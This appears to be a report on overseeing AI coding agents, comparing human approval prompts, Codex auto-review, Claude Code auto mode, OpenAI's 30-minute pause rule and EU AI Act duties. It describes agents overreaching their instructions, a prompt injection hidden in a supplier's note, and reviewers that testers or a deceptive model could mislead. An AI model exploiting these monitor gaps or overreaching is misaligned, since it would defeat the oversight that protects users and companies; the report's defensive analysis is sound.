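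Security teams should continue the test until the agent has stopped, even if the detector blocks the upload, because that is the only way to discover that the analyst needs another department's permission. They should also run it at least once on a Friday night. One success proves little, since even ten in a row are compatible with an alert path that fails about a quarter of the time.

The advisory firm IANS recommends a similar drill in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Exposes a Blind Spot in Agent Monitoring* (2026). In the drill, a company revokes an agent's access, reverses the agent's changes and times the whole exercise. IANS also suggests estimating how long a company's most privileged agent could misbehave before a person noticed. IANS faculty member George Gerchow believes the average company does not measure this, though IANS offers no survey to support his view.

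Each rule also needs a named owner who decides whether it blocks, and a deputy for when the owner is away. Medibank's case suggests that a mailbox cannot be the owner. IANS advises that every agent that holds credentials also have an owner, who may be a different person and who knows what would break if the agent stopped. If an outside firm monitors the alerts at night, the contract should state whether its analysts may end a session and, if not, whom they must call.

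Report-only status should have an expiry date, and preferably a stated number of harmless actions that the trial needs. On that date, the owner can switch the rule to blocking, send its alerts to a channel that gets a faster response, delete it, or keep it report-only until a new date and record the reason. The rule should not start blocking automatically, because it might do so when nobody is ready to deal with the false blocks. If the owner does nothing, the decision should go to the owner's manager, since the owner may have left the company.

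## Asking a person first, and acting when nobody answers

Asking a person first is an option between reporting and blocking. If a rule matches by mistake, the developer has to answer a question instead of being refused. The owner of a rule can take days to decide whether it should block, but an agent that asks for permission stands idle until it gets an answer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies the ways of involving people in agents' security and concludes that approval at run time is the only one that pauses the agent for a human decision.

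Pausing to ask a person protects a company only if that person recognises a dangerous request. In tests published in 2026, people approved between 24% and 86% of the dangerous requests they saw. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model answer most requests. OpenAI has also set a deadline for people to resolve its most serious alerts.

### What the prompt shows

A typical approval prompt shows the agent's next command, but the danger may come from something the agent did earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so a reviewer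 can spot the violation only by knowing what went into the file.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind and judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
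| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of arranging those facts better is uncertain. After adjustment, the data are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the rearranged version. Half the requests they saw were harmful, which probably kept them more alert than a developer who sees one harmful request in a thousand.

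Some approval prompts are close to useless because they show a command without its effect on the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found this problem in 31 of them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

People may pay more attention when asked about a whole plan than when asked about each step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, so these rates show that people read plans, but they are weak evidence of how much harm people catch.

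### How attention fades

Anthropic's engineering account *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 announcement gives 97%. Nearly all requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and these rates alone don't prove that anyone is careless.

To measure attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who believed they were joining an ordinary coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

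The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. But low stakes alone would not explain why the testers did so much worse later in the session.

Standing rules can spare people some of these questions, if people are willing to allow or forbid actions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group decided on every action and approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of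 the overreaching actions that those rules sent back to them.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but fewer prompts did not make people stricter. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which requests they saw later. Some of the overreach was also mild. Among people who decided on every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

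Many developers avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Among active command-line users, 43% had written a rule that lets the agent run programs in a language such as Python, which amounts to letting it run anything. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 incident reports. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company should not treat a long run of them as evidence that an action is safe to allow permanently.

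Few developers have a backup check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. It also reports that developers who watch an agent's output, and interrupt it when needed, review its approval requests less closely. That may be reasonable while they are watching, but it leaves little protection when they stop.

Careful review is also slow. In OpenAI's illustration of its own use of Codex, 720 of every 10,000 actions need approval. A person who spent 33 seconds on each, the median for Hossain and colleagues' best prompt, would take 6.6 hours to answer them all. The agent also has to wait for the person to notice each request, and one made at 7 p.m. may get no answer for 14 hours.

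### Codex's auto-review, step by step

Auto-review, the Codex feature that OpenAI tried on recordings from the July incident, gives these questions to another model. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the process:

1. The agent works in its sandbox, and anything the sandbox already allows runs without review.
2. When the agent needs to go further, for instance to reach a blocked website or edit a file elsewhere, it requests approval and the action waits.
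3. Codex sends the request to the reviewer, a separate agent, with a short transcript. This usually includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning.
4. The reviewer approves or denies the action and gives a reason. An approved action runs.
5. After a denial, Codex passes the reason to the agent and tells it not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent has to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user.
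6. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn, Codex interrupts the agent.

If the reviewer does not answer in time, Codex reports a timeout instead of a denial, with a message to the agent that a timeout does not prove the action is dangerous. This keeps the agent from treating a harmless action as forbidden just because the review was slow.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) follow the 720 requests through this process in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, who therefore answered three questions instead of 720.

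The reviewer never examined the other 9,280 actions, because they stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review will not protect anything valuable that a company's sandbox lets an agent access. Trębacz and colleagues add that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused, and that a deceptive model could write a request that looks innocent.

### Claude Code's auto mode

By contrast, Anthropic's reviewer, the classifier in auto mode, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. The agent therefore can't argue it into a bad decision, and instructions hidden in a web page never reach it. But the classifier sometimes lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

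File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. Other calls, such as shell commands and web requests, go first to a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, this filter flagged 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower stage then reasons about each flagged call before deciding whether to block it, which reduced the share of harmless calls blocked to 0.4%.

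The slower stage also let more dangerous actions through. It examines only calls that the filter has flagged, so it can release a dangerous call but cannot catch one the filter missed. On 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% after the filter to 17% after both stages.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions stopped |
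|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | – | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | – |
| Auto mode, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode, the dangerous commands in the tester study | 11% | – |
| Auto-review, requests that OpenAI's users had approved | – | 0.9% |
| Auto-review, synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% | – |
| Auto-review, synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | – |
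| People, the 1,053 paid testers | 86.4% | – |
| People deciding on every action (Yan) | 40.3% | 5.9% |

The rows come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show which product is better. The 17% reflects about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected those cases from actions someone had denied or flagged later, so the sample leaves out overreach nobody noticed. OpenAI's 0.7% covers three kinds of attack, and the figure rises to 9.8% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the extra missed actions not serious enough to deny.

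The 0.9% may include some denials that were correct. OpenAI counted a denial as a mistake if the user had approved the action, but users approve nearly everything.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review on critical infrastructure.

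Careful human review is hard to get, though. In the tester study, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the people blocked only six of those. Adding their review to auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Yan's study found a similar weakness in a third group, for whom a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the user. The users approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions.

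Sending only the difficult cases to a person can still create a lot of work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype built by Nuro, a self-driving technology company, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to Slack for a person to answer. If 50 developers' agents each made 200 calls a day and a tenth of those went to Slack, people would have to answer 1,000 requests a day, which would take more than nine hours at 33 seconds each. Nuro now uses auto mode.

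Anthropic also commissioned a direct comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. Most of that gap comes from the models rather than their reviewers, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without a reviewer. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded without a reviewer, so auto-review stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

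Model review also changes the earlier threshold calculation, because a false block usually leads to one retry instead of taking up a developer's time. If the cost of a false block falls from $50 to $1 and the other illustrative values stay the same, blocking is worthwhile when at least about one match in 45,000 is harmful. Even rules as noisy as those in Intezer's sample would then be worth enforcing. The saving depends on the agent finding an acceptable alternative to the blocked action.

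### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July incident, OpenAI set a default for cases where a reviewer, human or model, cannot tell whether an agent is doing harm. Its monitors read agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour. If those people cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

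If staff use all the time the rule allows, the delay is an hour:

| Minutes after the monitor surfaces the activity | Latest event under the rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | The monitor flags the activity |
| 30 | Staff receive the page |
| 60 | Staff pause the activity, unless they have shown that the alert is false |

At the average pace of the July agents' busiest day, an hour is enough for about 320 actions.

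The real delay could be longer, because the first 30 minutes are a goal and begin only when a monitor notices something. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which may weaken monitors that rely on that reasoning.

The 30-minute rule also depends on someone answering the page. If nobody does, the activity isn't paused and the agents keep running. In August 2026, OpenAI described infrastructure it was developing to terminate an evaluation automatically if the people paged did not respond within "a short period of time". It did not specify the length of that period or give a completion date. Unlike the 30-minute rule, which tells people what to do when they are unsure, automatic termination would make the system fail closed when nobody responds.

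Claude Code already has a default of this kind for a single agent. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process.

### How the rule moves the burden of proof

OpenAI's rule reverses the usual default, so an activity stops unless someone makes the case for letting it continue. This matters most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a needless pause costs $5,000 in lost computing time and a real intrusion would cost $500,000. Pausing is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of an intrusion is above about 1%. A responder who is 90% sure that an alert is harmless should therefore still pause, though many would let the activity run if left to their own judgement.

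The responder also has to show that the alert is a false positive, meaning that the reported activity did not happen. Explaining why an agent scanned the network is not enough, because the scan did happen.

An overloaded team will pause more activities. At the pace of the analysts whom Li and colleagues studied, a single responder could probably resolve one page within the deadline but not three at once. The unresolved activities would stop, which is safer than letting them run while their alerts wait in a queue. However, responders who dislike interrupting their colleagues' experiments may start to call alerts false too readily. OpenAI could detect this by having someone else review a sample of the dismissed alerts.

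### Who may stop an agent and who may restart it

OpenAI lets paged responders end the experiments involved. It was also developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. The authority to end experiments is of little use without such tools, as OpenAI learned in July when its shutdown missed one of its research models.

OpenAI's August plan was less definite about restarting. In it, the company promised a protocol specifying who decides to pause or terminate an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve restoration, but did not name those people.

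More people should have the authority to stop an evaluation than to restart it. If an on-call analyst stops one needlessly, the company loses some computing time, but if a manager restarts it with the cause still in place, the incident may happen again. Whoever approves the restart should therefore have to state what caused the alert and what has changed since, using information from the people who investigated it. OpenAI's July restart did not meet this standard.

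Individual developers have some of this authority over their own agents. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of an action that auto-review has denied. The approval covers only that exact action, and the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if company policy does not let users override that kind of denial. Auto mode's classifier is meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, but a user can still switch to another mode or run the command by hand. A company that wants to reserve such decisions for its security team would also have to restrict those routes.

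### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon make this kind of authority compulsory for some systems. The EU AI Act applies its human-oversight rules to "high-risk" AI, which falls into two groups. Annex III lists uses such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk merely because it is an agent, but an agent that ranks job applicants probably is.

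The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit each system's risks and autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which the approval studies measured.

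The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

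Neither article requires software to block actions automatically or sets a time limit for a person to step in. Article 14 mostly requires what Baum and Laux call a switch, meaning a person who can intervene. It requires what they call a gate only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

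A company could therefore use report-only alerts as part of its oversight of a high-risk system. But it would struggle to show that the oversight was effective if the alerts went to a mailbox nobody read, or to an analyst without the authority to stop the system.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Both articles will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A system on the market before those dates generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk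 systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.
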